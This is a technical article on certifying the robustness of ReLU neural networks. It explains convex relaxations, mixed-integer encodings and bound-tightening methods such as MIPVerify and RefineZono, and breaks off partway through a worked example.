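# Refining Neural Network Certification with Mixed-Integer Solvers

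## What certification asks and why fast methods fall short

Certifying a neural network means proving that some property holds for every input in a given set. This property is usually that the predicted class does not change. Interest in such proofs grew after researchers found that tiny changes to an image, often invisible to a person, can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. Attack programs search for such changes, but a failed search does not show that none exist. A certifier, or verifier, analyzes the whole set of inputs at once.

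Fast verifiers do this by computing a range of possible values for every neuron. The ranges are valid but loose, sometimes too loose to complete the proof. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives an example small enough to check by hand, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two outputs, A and B. Output A never falls below 3.25 and output B never exceeds 3, so A is always larger. DeepZ, a fast verifier introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), can prove only that A is at least 1.65 and B at most 3.6. Those bounds don't rule out B being larger, so the verifier has to answer "unknown" even though the network is robust. Refinement is meant to close this gap by replacing some of the loose ranges inside the network with tighter ones computed by an optimisation solver.

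The gap is wide on ordinary networks too. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) tested a network with only 500 hidden neurons that classifies MNIST images of handwritten digits. Attacks succeeded on some images, so at most 90% could be robust. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which had won the field's four most recent competitions at the time, certified 33% of the images with a limit of 10 seconds per image and 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Even with the longer limit, half the images stayed undecided, and some of them may have counterexamples that the attacks missed.

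### The property and the possible answers

Let f be a network that computes one score per class, x₀ an input with correct class c, and ε a small positive number. The maximum norm measures a change to an image by the largest change to any single pixel, so the set of allowed inputs is

B = { x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }.

For a rival class j, the margin is the correct class's score minus the rival's. The network is locally robust at x₀ when every margin has a positive minimum:

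min over x in B of ( f_c(x) − f_j(x) ) > 0, for every j ≠ c.

With ten classes this makes nine minimisation problems, one for each rival class. Checking every image is infeasible. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel give 2⁷⁸⁴ images. A verifier does not need the exact minimum, because any proved lower bound above zero is enough to rule out that rival. If the lower bound is below zero, the result is inconclusive, since the true minimum may still be positive.

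A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes this as never returning "unknown". An incomplete verifier is sound but may return "unknown" even when the property holds. Precision is the share of test inputs that a verifier certifies. If two sound verifiers are tested on the same images, the one with higher precision is better at finding proofs, since neither can certify a false property.

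### Where the difficulty sits

A layer of a standard network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and adds constants, an affine map z = Wa + b, then applies an activation function to each result. According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025), the most common activation function today is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). The ReLU is on when z is positive, and leaves the value unchanged. It is off when z is negative, and outputs zero. A neuron's value z before the ReLU is called its pre-activation.

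Without the ReLUs, the network would be a single affine map, and a short formula would give its minimum over B. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs, but only from some of them. Suppose an analysis has proved neuron bounds l and u, meaning that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in B. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU always outputs z. If u ≤ 0, it always outputs 0. In both cases the ReLU is stable and acts as a linear function, so a verifier can treat it exactly without extra computation. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable and may output z for some inputs and 0 for others.

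Whether a ReLU counts as unstable depends on the proved bounds as well as the network. A ReLU that never switches in B still counts as unstable if its bounds are loose enough to straddle zero.

### Three fast analyses

Interval propagation is the simplest way to get neuron bounds. It keeps one interval per neuron, with a centre and a radius. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes an affine layer as mapping the centre m to Wm + b and the radius r to |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

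Interval propagation bounds each neuron separately, so it ignores how neurons depend on each other. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, show this with two neurons that share one input x between 0 and 1. One computes 2x, the other computes −x, and the output is their sum. That sum is x, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval propagation adds [0, 2] and [−1, 0] to get [−1, 2], which is three times as wide. The upper end, 2, would require x = 1 in the first neuron and x = 0 in the second.

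Zonotopes repair this for affine layers. DeepZ gives each neuron a linear expression in shared noise terms, each ranging over [−1, 1]. In the example, x is 0.5 + 0.5η, so the two neurons are 1 + η and −0.5 − 0.5η, and their sum is 0.5 + 0.5η, which has exactly the right range. An unstable ReLU has no such exact expression. DeepZ replaces its output by

λz + μ + μη_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

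where η_new is a fresh noise term. Plotted with z across and the output upwards, the permitted values fill a parallelogram between two parallel lines of slope λ. It has the smallest area of any zonotope rule that changes one neuron at a time, but its lower edge dips below zero, where no ReLU output can lie.

DeepPoly, from the *Abstract Domain* paper, and CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), bound each neuron below and above by linear functions. Both verifiers use practically the same rule for an unstable ReLU. The upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is z if u is larger than −l and 0 if it is smaller, whichever leaves less area between the lines. To bound a neuron from above, the verifier writes it as a sum over the previous layer and replaces each term with its upper line where the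 coefficient is positive and its lower line where it is negative. It repeats this back-substitution until only input pixels remain. The largest value of the resulting expression over B is its value at x₀ plus ε times the sum of the absolute pixel coefficients. For m layers of n neurons, CROWN's computation grows as m²n³, and Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

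A small network from the DeepPoly paper can be used to compare the three methods. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1]. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₁ − x₂, so both pre-activations range over [−2, 2]. Each passes through a ReLU, and the next neuron adds the results. The true range of the sum is [0, 2], because the sum equals 2x₁ when both ReLUs are on. Interval propagation gives [0, 4]. DeepZ's rule gives [−1, 3]. Back-substitution gives [0, 3], because x₂ cancels when the two upper lines are added, leaving x₁ + 2.

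The same paper shows why a verifier should bound the margin as one expression. At the end of that network, subtracting the separate ranges of the two outputs gives a lower bound of −1 on the margin, which is too low to certify the network. Back-substituting the difference gives a lower bound of 1, which certifies it.

### The triangle relaxation

The rules for DeepZ and DeepPoly are both convex relaxations: they replace the bent graph of the ReLU by a convex set that contains it. The smallest such set for one ReLU between l and u is the triangle relaxation, which Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used in an early verifier. Writing a for the ReLU's output, it consists of three linear constraints:

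a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The ReLU's graph runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs to (u, u). A straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) completes a triangle with area −lu/2, half that of DeepZ's parallelogram. DeepPoly's set keeps the triangle's upper edge and only one of its two lower edges. With l = −1 and u = 3, the areas are 1.5 for the triangle relaxation, 2 for DeepPoly and 3 for DeepZ.

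The fast methods do not use the full triangle because it has two lower lines per ReLU, and back-substitution would have to follow both choices at every term. Singh and colleagues calculate that an expression with p positive coefficients would turn into 2ᵖ lower bounds in one step. A solver can keep both constraints without listing the combinations.

Even the triangle is not tight enough in general, because it treats each ReLU separately. In the small network above, when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both pre-activations and both true outputs are 1, but the triangle allows each output to be as high as 1.5. The best upper bound on the sum therefore stays at 3, although the true maximum is 2.

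### Why the errors grow with depth

Relaxing a ReLU widens its output range, which loosens the bounds on neurons in the next layer. Looser bounds make that layer's triangles or parallelograms larger, since their area grows with both −l and u. They can also turn stable ReLUs into unstable ones, each of which then needs its own relaxation. An early error therefore affects every later layer. In the example with outputs A and B, DeepZ's imprecision starts at a single ReLU in the first hidden layer, whose zonotope allows values down to −0.5.

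Mao and colleagues quantified the loss for intervals, using networks without ReLUs so that only the lost dependence matters. For two layers, the exact radius is |W₂W₁|ε, but intervals give |W₂||W₁|ε because taking absolute values first prevents terms of opposite sign from cancelling. With random Gaussian weights and 500 hidden neurons, the expected exact radius is about 5.6% of the expected interval radius. This ratio falls exponentially with depth, and their bound puts it below 0.02% for six layers of that width. Networks with ReLUs showed the same trend at initialisation.

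One answer is to train the network to suit the verifier. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, concede that interval bounds "can be quite weak for general networks" but show that suitable training makes them tight. This training lowers ordinary accuracy. On the colour-image dataset CIFAR-10, at ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured 63.0% ordinary accuracy after interval-based training, against 81.2% after training on attacked images. Liao and colleagues add that whoever verifies a network often cannot retrain it, for instance because they lack access to the data. Their comparison also shows that a network's size has little to do with how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN decided every image for a network with 107,496 ReLUs that had been trained for easy verification, though that network classified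 only 29% of images correctly.

### What the solvers do

A linear program (LP) maximizes or minimizes a linear function under linear constraints. The affine layers and the triangle relaxation can both be written as linear constraints, so an LP solver can compute the tightest bound the relaxation allows on any neuron in polynomial time. This is still much slower than back-substitution, and the relaxation limits how tight the bounds can be.

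A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can describe the network exactly by giving each unstable ReLU a binary variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the program becomes an LP. The small network has four on/off patterns, so finding the exact bound means checking four easy cases. The sum doesn't exceed 2 in any of them.

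With k unstable ReLUs there are 2ᵏ patterns. MILP solvers avoid checking most of them by proving that whole groups cannot contain the optimum, but this is not guaranteed to work well on a given network. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Exact solving can also be slow in practice. Liao and colleagues ran a MILP solver on the exact encoding of a network with 500 hidden neurons, for up to 10,000 seconds per image. It certified 40% of the images, the same share as α,β-CROWN, and took 6,100 seconds on average.

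## The exact encoding of a network and its need for good bounds

The exact encoding turns each unstable ReLU into linear constraints that contain its binary variable. Let z be the neuron's pre-activation, with proved bounds l < 0 < u, and let y be the ReLU's output, max(0, z). The triangle constraints above used the letter a for that output. From here on, a is the binary variable, 1 for on and 0 for off. The standard encoding is

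y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a ∈ {0, 1}.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) proved this encoding correct by checking both values of a.

If a = 0, the constraints y ≤ ua and y ≥ 0 force y = 0. Then y ≥ z allows only inputs with z ≤ 0, as it should. The remaining constraint becomes 0 ≤ z − l, which always holds because l is a lower bound on z.

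Suppose instead that a = 1. Then y ≤ z − l(1 − a) becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. The constraint y ≥ 0 then allows only inputs with z ≥ 0, and y ≤ u always holds because u is an upper bound on z. At z = 0, both values of a are feasible and give an output of 0.

To encode a whole network, the verifier adds the affine equations of each layer and the limits on each pixel, then uses the solver to minimise the margin over one rival class. The program stays compact, with one binary variable and four inequalities per unstable ReLU.

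The constants l and u have to be valid before the solver starts. If the verifier set u = 2 for a neuron that can reach 3, the constraint y ≤ ua would exclude the inputs that take it above 2, and one of them might be the counterexample. Loose bounds don't exclude any of these inputs, since the case check uses only l ≤ z ≤ u, but they make the solver take longer.

### Relaxing the binary variable gives the triangle

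A MILP solver first drops the requirement that each variable a be a whole number, lets it range over [0, 1], and solves the resulting LP. For a single ReLU, this relaxed encoding permits exactly the points (z, y) in the triangle relaxation.

Start with any z, y and a that satisfy the relaxed constraints. Multiply y ≤ ua by −l and y ≤ z − l(1 − a) by u, both of which are positive, and add the results. The terms containing a cancel, leaving

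(u − l)y ≤ u(z − l).

Dividing by u − l gives y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle. The lower edges, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, are already among the constraints.

For the other direction, take any point (z, y) in the triangle and set a = y/u, which lies between 0 and 1 because 0 ≤ y ≤ u. The constraint y ≤ ua then holds with equality. Dividing the inequality above by u and rearranging gives y ≤ z − l(1 − y/u), which is the remaining constraint. Every point in the triangle therefore has a permitted value of a.

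The solver's first LP gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation of the whole network. If that bound doesn't settle the question, the solver picks a ReLU whose a is fractional and creates two subproblems, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1. Within each subproblem that ReLU is exact, while the undecided ones keep their triangles. The solver runs another LP on each subproblem, discards those whose bound is already good enough, and splits the rest. This procedure is called branch and bound, and the sizes of the triangles affect every bound it computes.

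The triangle is the tightest convex set for z and y alone, but z is a weighted sum of several inputs, each with its own range. Huchette and colleagues describe an extended formulation that uses those ranges and gives the tightest possible relaxation of a single neuron. It needs extra variables for every input to the neuron, and in practice it often performs worse than its tightness would suggest. A compromise splits the weighted sum into a few groups and adds variables only for the groups. Giving the solver a logical rule such as "if a = 0, then y ≤ 0" avoids l and u altogether, but according to *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs* (Grimstad and Andersson, 2019), such rules tend to produce very hard problems. Most verification researchers keep the four constraints and look for better constants.

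### What tighter bounds change

Tighter bounds on a ReLU's input z shrink its triangle relaxation, which strengthens the LP in every subproblem where the ReLU is undecided. If the bounds show that the ReLU is stable, the verifier can encode it as y = z or y = 0 and drop its binary variable, which halves the number of on/off patterns.

Both effects appear in the small network used earlier, where a neuron adds two ReLU outputs. Its true range is [0, 2], against [0, 3] from an LP and [0, 4] from intervals. Suppose this neuron also subtracts 1.5 before applying its own ReLU. Its pre-activation z then has these bounds:

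| Method | l | u | Highest relaxed output at z = 0 | Area of triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 1.88 |
| LP | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Exact MILP | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The true output at z = 0 is 0, so the fourth column gives the error. Exact bounds reduce this error by more than half compared with interval bounds, and reduce the area by a factor of five.

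If the neuron subtracts 2.5 instead, its true range is [−2.5, −0.5], so the ReLU is off for every input. With exact bounds, the verifier can prove this and needs no binary variable for the neuron. The LP gives an upper bound of 0.5 and interval arithmetic gives 1.5. Because both are positive, using either one would add an unnecessary binary variable.

### Progressive tightening

Good bounds take time to compute. To find the tightest bounds on a neuron, a verifier must minimise and maximise its pre-activation over the exact encoding of all earlier layers, and each of those problems is a MILP. The verifier therefore has to divide its time between finding bounds ("build time" in Tjeng and colleagues' terms) and solving the main problem ("solve time").

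The verifier MIPVerify saves build time by using slower bounding methods only where they can still improve the encoding. For each neuron, it first computes an upper bound by interval arithmetic. If that bound is zero or less, the ReLU is off and MIPVerify stops. Otherwise it computes the interval lower bound and stops if that is zero or more. If the interval straddles zero, it solves LPs for the same two bounds, again stopping once the sign is settled. Tighter bounds on a stable ReLU would not help, because its encoding is already exact. MIPVerify also skips the LPs in the first layer, where interval bounds are exact because the pixels vary independently.

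Tjeng and colleagues measured the benefit of progressive tightening on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. Build time averaged 3.44 seconds per image and solve time 0.08 seconds, compared with 7.66 and 0.11 seconds when they went straight to LPs for every neuron. The number of subproblems was the same with both procedures.

Two other tests show how much the solver depends on its constants. In one, the researchers computed bounds over all valid images instead of a small box around each image. Those bounds work for every image, so after an initial 3,593 seconds, build time fell to 1.49 seconds per image, but solve time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. In the other, they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, as several earlier verifiers had done. Total time rose from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds. Nearly all the increase was in build time, probably because the LPs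 that bound later layers also contain the weakened constraints.

The same study helps explain why a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Two networks with identical architecture but different training had on average 121 and 546 unstable ReLUs per image, and took 3.5 and 136 seconds to verify. The number of unstable ReLUs does not fully explain the difficulty, however. A CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, 1,906 of them unstable, took 15 seconds, while an MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds. The bounds alone ruled out about seven of the nine rival classes for the CIFAR-10 network before the main solve, but none for the MNIST network.

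MIPVerify was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, an earlier complete verifier, and it produced the first exact figure for an MNIST classifier's robustness at ε = 0.1. Counterexamples existed for 4.38% of the test images, and the verifier certified all the others. The classifier was the 4,804-ReLU network, which had been trained to make such proofs easy. For more than 95% of images, the solver never had to split on a binary variable, so the bounds and the first relaxation were usually enough to decide the result.

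### Comparing three sources of bounds

Tjeng and colleagues suggested that a method between intervals and LPs in speed and tightness might reduce build times further. Singh and colleagues tested this with zonotopes in RefineZono, the verifier introduced in the *Boosting* paper. In its complete mode, RefineZono first runs DeepZ on the whole network. If DeepZ can't certify the image, RefineZono uses DeepZ's neuron bounds as the constants in the exact encoding, and a MILP solver decides the property. The next section covers RefineZono's other mode, which also refines bounds inside the network.

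The test used an MNIST network labelled 3×50, with 160 neurons, and the correctly classified images among the first 100 in the test set. The researchers set ε to 0.03, a value at which DeepZ alone certified fewer than 40% of the images. They also built two variants, one that took its bounds from intervals and one that took them from LPs. Like the original method, both called the MILP solver only when the faster analysis failed.

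| Bounds used in the encoding | Images certified | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | 85% | 28 s |
| Intervals | 85% | 123 s |
| LP | 85% | 35 s |

The equal precision is expected because all three variants end in a complete solve and all had time to finish. The bounds changed only the speed. With intervals, the whole procedure was more than four times slower than with zonotopes, even though intervals take the least computation. The difference between zonotopes and LPs is much smaller, and one network of this size is weak evidence for ranking them.

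The time spent solving LPs matters more on larger networks. For a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, computing LP bounds took over 20 minutes per image before the MILP solver started. Singh and colleagues found intervals too imprecise to provide the initial bounds for this network. RefineZono averaged 14 minutes on it, but in its incomplete mode, so this does not compare two complete verifiers.

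Singh and colleagues also ran the complete mode on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance that researchers often use as a benchmark. They tested a property known to be hard on a network with six layers of 50 neurons and only five inputs. They divided the input region into 6,300 smaller regions and certified all of them in 227 seconds, or about 0.04 seconds each. This was more than four times faster than the best earlier verifier. Dividing the region helped because smaller input regions give tighter bounds for every neuron. Dividing it evenly isn't feasible when the input has 784 pixels instead of five values.

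### Optimisation-based bound tightening

Optimisation-based bound tightening, an older technique from global optimisation, computes a variable's bounds by minimising and maximising it. For a neural network, the solver works through the layers in order and solves two problems per neuron, using the bounds already found for earlier layers. The problems can be exact MILPs or their LP relaxations. The solver can stop a MILP early because its current dual bound, a value it has proved the optimum cannot pass, is a valid neuron bound even if it is not the tightest.

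The number of problems is a serious obstacle. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) reports that even LP tightening scales badly to deep and large networks, because it needs two LPs for each neuron. A network with nine layers of 200 neurons needs 3,600 LPs. Those within one layer are independent and can run in parallel, but the layers must be processed in order.

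MILP bounds are tighter than LP bounds, but the size of the gap depends on the network's depth. Grimstad and Andersson compared the methods on ten random networks with 50 hidden neurons. Their measure of average looseness was 3.66 for intervals, 1.94 for LPs and 1.26 for exact MILPs. In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) trained 96 MNIST networks and found that LP and MILP bounds were very similar on most of them. But the relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer. In the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, the LP bound was twice the MILP bound.

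Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, studied a case where depth matters a great deal. Their networks steer a physical system, and the question is how far the system can drift in a given direction after four time steps. Answering it means chaining several copies of the network together, so even a shallow controller becomes a deep problem. They trained 100 controllers with six layers of 10 neurons and allowed up to an hour for each main MILP:

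| Bounds | Time for bounds | Time for main MILP | Solved within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
| CROWN | 1.35 s | 933 s | 73 |
| LP, standard encoding | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 |
| LP, inputs split into four groups | 85 s | 272 s | 96 |
| Exact MILP | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 |

The times for the main MILP are averages over the controllers that every method solved, so they leave out the hardest cases. For a single question about one of these easier controllers, LP bounds gave the lowest total time and exact bounds the highest, but only exact bounds let the solver reach an answer for all 100 controllers. α-CROWN, which improves CROWN's bounds by adjusting the slopes of its lower lines, can in principle match LP bounds from the standard encoding. On these deep problems, however, it took 65 seconds, compared with 9 for the LP, and its bounds were looser.

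Sosnin and Tsay also point out that the same bounds can be reused for many problems, since outlining the set of reachable states means solving one MILP for each direction. Based on the averages above, exact tightening takes less computation overall than standard LP tightening from the third direction on. Image certification allows less reuse. The bounds for one image can be used for all nine rival classes, but the next image has a different input box and needs new bounds.

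For controllers with a single layer of 60 neurons, exact tightening had little benefit. Every method solved all 100 problems. Exact tightening reduced the solve time, but the tightening itself took 431 seconds, while the solve time with interval bounds averaged only 63 seconds.

Badilla and colleagues also used their bounds to search for misclassified images, with a limit of one hour per problem. They solved the most problems to optimality with MILP bounds. But when problems solved to within 1% of the optimum also count, LP bounds did better overall, and they beat MILP bounds on networks with two layers of 800 neurons. This measure is arguably closer to what certification needs, since a verifier only has to show that the margin is above zero. MILP bounds did best on the deepest networks. Badilla and colleagues recommend LP bounds as a rule of thumb, and suggest a hybrid that uses MILPs only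 for the deeper layers.

Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, went further and left MILP tightening out of their study because they judged that the effort it takes quickly outweighs the time it saves later. They based this judgement on earlier work and did not test it. They were also solving a different problem, finding the minimum of a network that approximates a function of two variables, where the user may need only one solve. Their judgement doesn't rule out a limited use of MILPs in certification, where a few tighter bounds may turn an "unknown" into a proof.

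Across 1,080 networks, LP tightening reduced the distance between the bounds l and u to 54% of what interval bounds gave and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. On problems that the solver finished both ways, solve times with tightening were 57% of those without. But tightening barely increased the number of problems solved within the 300-second limit, from 911 to 912.

A further experiment shows that narrower bounds are not always better. A ReLU's output doubles when its input doubles, so one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor without changing what the network computes. Plate and colleagues chose these factors to make the weights small. The distance between the interval bounds fell to 39% of its former value, but solve times fell only to 94%, and no additional neurons became stable.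 This is because rescaling shrinks a neuron's true range and its computed bounds by the same factor, so the triangle shrinks along with everything it contains. The solver benefits from bounds that are closer to the true range relative to its width.

Training had a much larger effect than tightening in the same study. The solver finished 151 of 360 problems when networks were trained without a penalty on large weights, and 358 when they were trained with a moderate one. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) penalised wide bounds and unstable neurons in the training objective, and cut MILP solve times by up to four orders of magnitude. Neither method helps someone who has to certify a network without retraining it.

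Optimisation-based tightening is still used for such fixed problems, including some outside neural networks. *FOMTools* (2026) describes a package for developing optimisation algorithms that encodes an algorithm's worst-case behaviour as a MILP and tightens the MILP's bounds with LPs. When theory gives other valid bounds on the same variable, the package keeps the tighter lower bound and the tighter upper bound. A neural network verifier can do the same with bounds from different analyses, because the true value must lie inside all of them.

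## Refining intermediate bounds layer by layer

In its complete mode, RefineZono uses neuron bounds only to prepare one large MILP. In its incomplete mode, it runs DeepZ one layer at a time and uses a solver to tighten the bounds on each layer's ReLU inputs before relaxing the ReLUs. Each relaxation then adds less error, so the next layer starts from a tighter approximation.

### The refinement loop

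RefineZono stores two things for each neuron: a linear expression in the shared noise terms, as in DeepZ, and an interval [l, u]. The interval starts out as the range of the expression but may become narrower. The procedure of Singh and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Write each input as its centre plus its radius times its own noise term. For an image, pixel i becomes x₀ᵢ + εηᵢ.
2. Apply the next affine layer to the expressions, which is exact. For each neuron, set l and u to the constant term minus and plus the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.
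3. Except in the first layer, choose some neurons. For each one, use a solver to minimise and maximise the pre-activation z, subject to the constraints of all layers so far. Call the results l′ and u′.
4. Replace l with the larger of l and l′, and u with the smaller of u and u′.
5. Apply the ReLU rule with the new l and u.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the output layer, then check whether the correct class's score is always higher than the rival's.

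As in MIPVerify, the first layer needs no solver, because its inputs vary independently and the bounds from step 2 are already exact. In deeper layers, the terms of the sum are ReLU outputs that depend on each other, and the expressions contain noise terms left by earlier relaxations. As a result, the lowest value of an expression may be one that no real input produces.

The refined bounds enter the ReLU rule in step 5 and serve as constants in the solver's problems for later layers, where they shrink the triangle relaxations and remove binary variables. Tightening a neuron's bounds in the second layer can therefore improve the bounds in the fifth, even if the solver isn't run on the layers between them. RefineZono solves MILPs for early layers and LPs for deeper ones, with a time limit on each problem.

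### The ReLU rule with refined bounds

Let ẑ be the expression for a pre-activation z. RefineZono keeps DeepZ's rule but takes l and u from the stored interval, which may be narrower than the range of ẑ. A stable ReLU outputs ẑ or 0, and an unstable one outputs

λẑ + μ + μη_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The slope λ is chosen to minimise the area of a parallelogram that contains the ReLU's graph in the plane of inputs and outputs. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives such a parallelogram. In the DeepZ paper, Singh and colleagues calculate its area as (1 − λ)u(u − l) for slopes up to u/(u − l), and as λ(−l)(u − l) for steeper ones. The first formula decreases as λ grows and the second increases, so the area is smallest at λ = u/(u − l), where it equals −ul. Moving either bound towards zero reduces this minimum area.

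### Why the procedure is sound

The proof is by induction over the layers. It shows that, for any allowed input x, after every step some choice of noise values in [−1, 1] makes the expression of every neuron in the current layer equal its true value for x, and that each true value lies in the neuron's stored interval.

**Input.** Every allowed pixel value equals x₀ᵢ + εηᵢ for some ηᵢ in [−1, 1], so the claim holds at the start.

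In an affine layer, the expressions obey the same equations as the true values, so the same noise values still produce the true values. The interval from step 2 contains every value the expression can take, including the true one.

By induction, the bounds stored for earlier layers are valid, so the exact encoding permits the network's true values for x. An LP relaxation also permits them because it only adds points. Therefore l′, the minimum of z over all permitted points, can't exceed the true value of z. If the solver stops early, its dual bound is at most l′, so it is also valid. Since l and l′ are both valid lower bounds, so is the larger of the two. The same argument applies to upper bounds.

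**ReLU.** If the ReLU is stable, the rule is exact. Otherwise there must be a value of η_new in [−1, 1] for which λz + μ + μη_new equals max(0, z). Such a value exists whenever

0 ≤ max(0, z) − λz ≤ 2μ.

If z ≥ 0, the middle term is (1 − λ)z, which is at most (1 − λ)u = 2μ. If z < 0, it is −λz, which is at most −λl = 2μ. The other neurons in the layer don't use η_new, so choosing its value doesn't change their expressions.

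At the output layer, the claim means that the set RefineZono computes contains the network's true scores for every allowed input. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in that set, the network classifies every allowed input correctly.

The ReLU step requires only that the true value of z lie between l and u. The expression ẑ may still take values outside that interval, which affects precision but not soundness.

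Software can now check arguments like this one. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, which takes a short description of a certifier and tries to prove each of its rules sound. A rule for an operation such as ReLU is sound if, whenever the true inputs lie inside the certifier's description of them, the true outputs lie inside its description of the outputs. ProveSound turns this condition into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. For a version of RefineZono, it verified the ReLU rule in about a second and the affine rule, for layers of up to 2,048 neurons, in 330 seconds. The proof covers networks of any depth.

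However, that version uses a simpler rule for unstable ReLUs. It sets the output to u/2 + (u/2)η_new, which is the parallelogram with slope 0. The automatic proof therefore doesn't cover the sloped rule, which still needs the argument above. The proof also applies to the mathematical description of the certifier, not the code that researchers run.

### A worked example

The network with outputs A and B from the introduction is the one Singh and colleagues use to illustrate RefineZono. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1], and it computes

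- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂;
- x₅ = max(0, x₃) and x₆ = max(0, x₄);
- x₇ = x₅ − x₆ + 1 and x₈ = x₅ − x₆ − 1;
- x₉ = max(0, x₇) and x₁₀ = max(0, x₈);
- x₁₁ = 2x₉ + x₁₀ + 1.25 and x₁₂ = x₉ − x₁₀ + 1.

Output A is x₁₁ and output B is x₁₂. The original network applies one more ReLU to each, but both values are always positive, so the ReLU changes nothing. The property to prove is that x₁₁ is always larger than x₁₂.

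**First layer.** The inputs become x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5η₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5η₂. The affine layer gives x₃ = 1 + 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₂, with range [0, 2], and x₄ = 0.5η₁ − 0.5η₂, with range [−1, 1]. Both ranges are exact. The first ReLU is stable, so x₅ = x₃. The second is unstable, with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, which gives

x₆ = 0.25 + 0.25η₁ − 0.25η₂ + 0.25η₃.

The lowest value of this expression is −0.5.

**Second layer.** The next affine layer gives

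x₇ = 1.75 + 0.25η₁ + 0.75η₂ − 0.25η₃, with range [0.5, 3], and

x₈ = −0.25 + 0.25η₁ + 0.75η₂ − 0.25η₃, with range [−1.5, 1].

The solver then refines these ranges. The exact encoding has only one binary variable, for the ReLU after x₄, so it is easy to solve by hand. If that ReLU is off, x₅ − x₆ equals x₁ + x₂. If it is on, x₅ − x₆ equals x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂), which is 2x₂. Neither expression can be negative, and both are zero when x₁ = x₂ = 0. The lower bound on x₇ therefore rises from 0.5 to 1, and the lower bound on x₈ rises from −1.5 to −1. The upper bounds were already exact.

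An LP would not have achieved this. When both inputs are 0, the true value of x₆ is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows it to be as high as 0.5. The LP's lower bounds on x₇ and x₈ are therefore 0.5 and −1.5, the same as DeepZ's.

**Second ReLU layer.** Since x₇ is always positive, x₉ = x₇. The ReLU after x₈ is unstable, and its rule depends on the lower bound. With the original bound of −1.5, the rule has λ = 0.4 and μ = 0.3. With the refined bound of −1, it has λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. The two results are

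x₁₀ = 0.2 + 0.1η₁ + 0.3η₂ − 0.1η₃ + 0.3η₄ (DeepZ), and

x₁₀ = 0.125 + 0.125η₁ + 0.375η₂ − 0.125η₃ + 0.25η₄ (refined).

**Output layer.** Without refinement, the outputs are

x₁₁ = 4.95 + 0.6η₁ + 1.8η₂ − 0.6η₃ + 0.3η₄, which is at least 1.65, and

x₁₂ = 2.55 + 0.15η₁ + 0.45η₂ − 0.15η₃ − 0.3η₄, which is at most 3.6.

These bounds overlap, so DeepZ fails. With refinement, the expressions become

x₁₁ = 4.875 + 0.625η₁ + 1.875η₂ − 0.625η₃ + 0.25η₄ and

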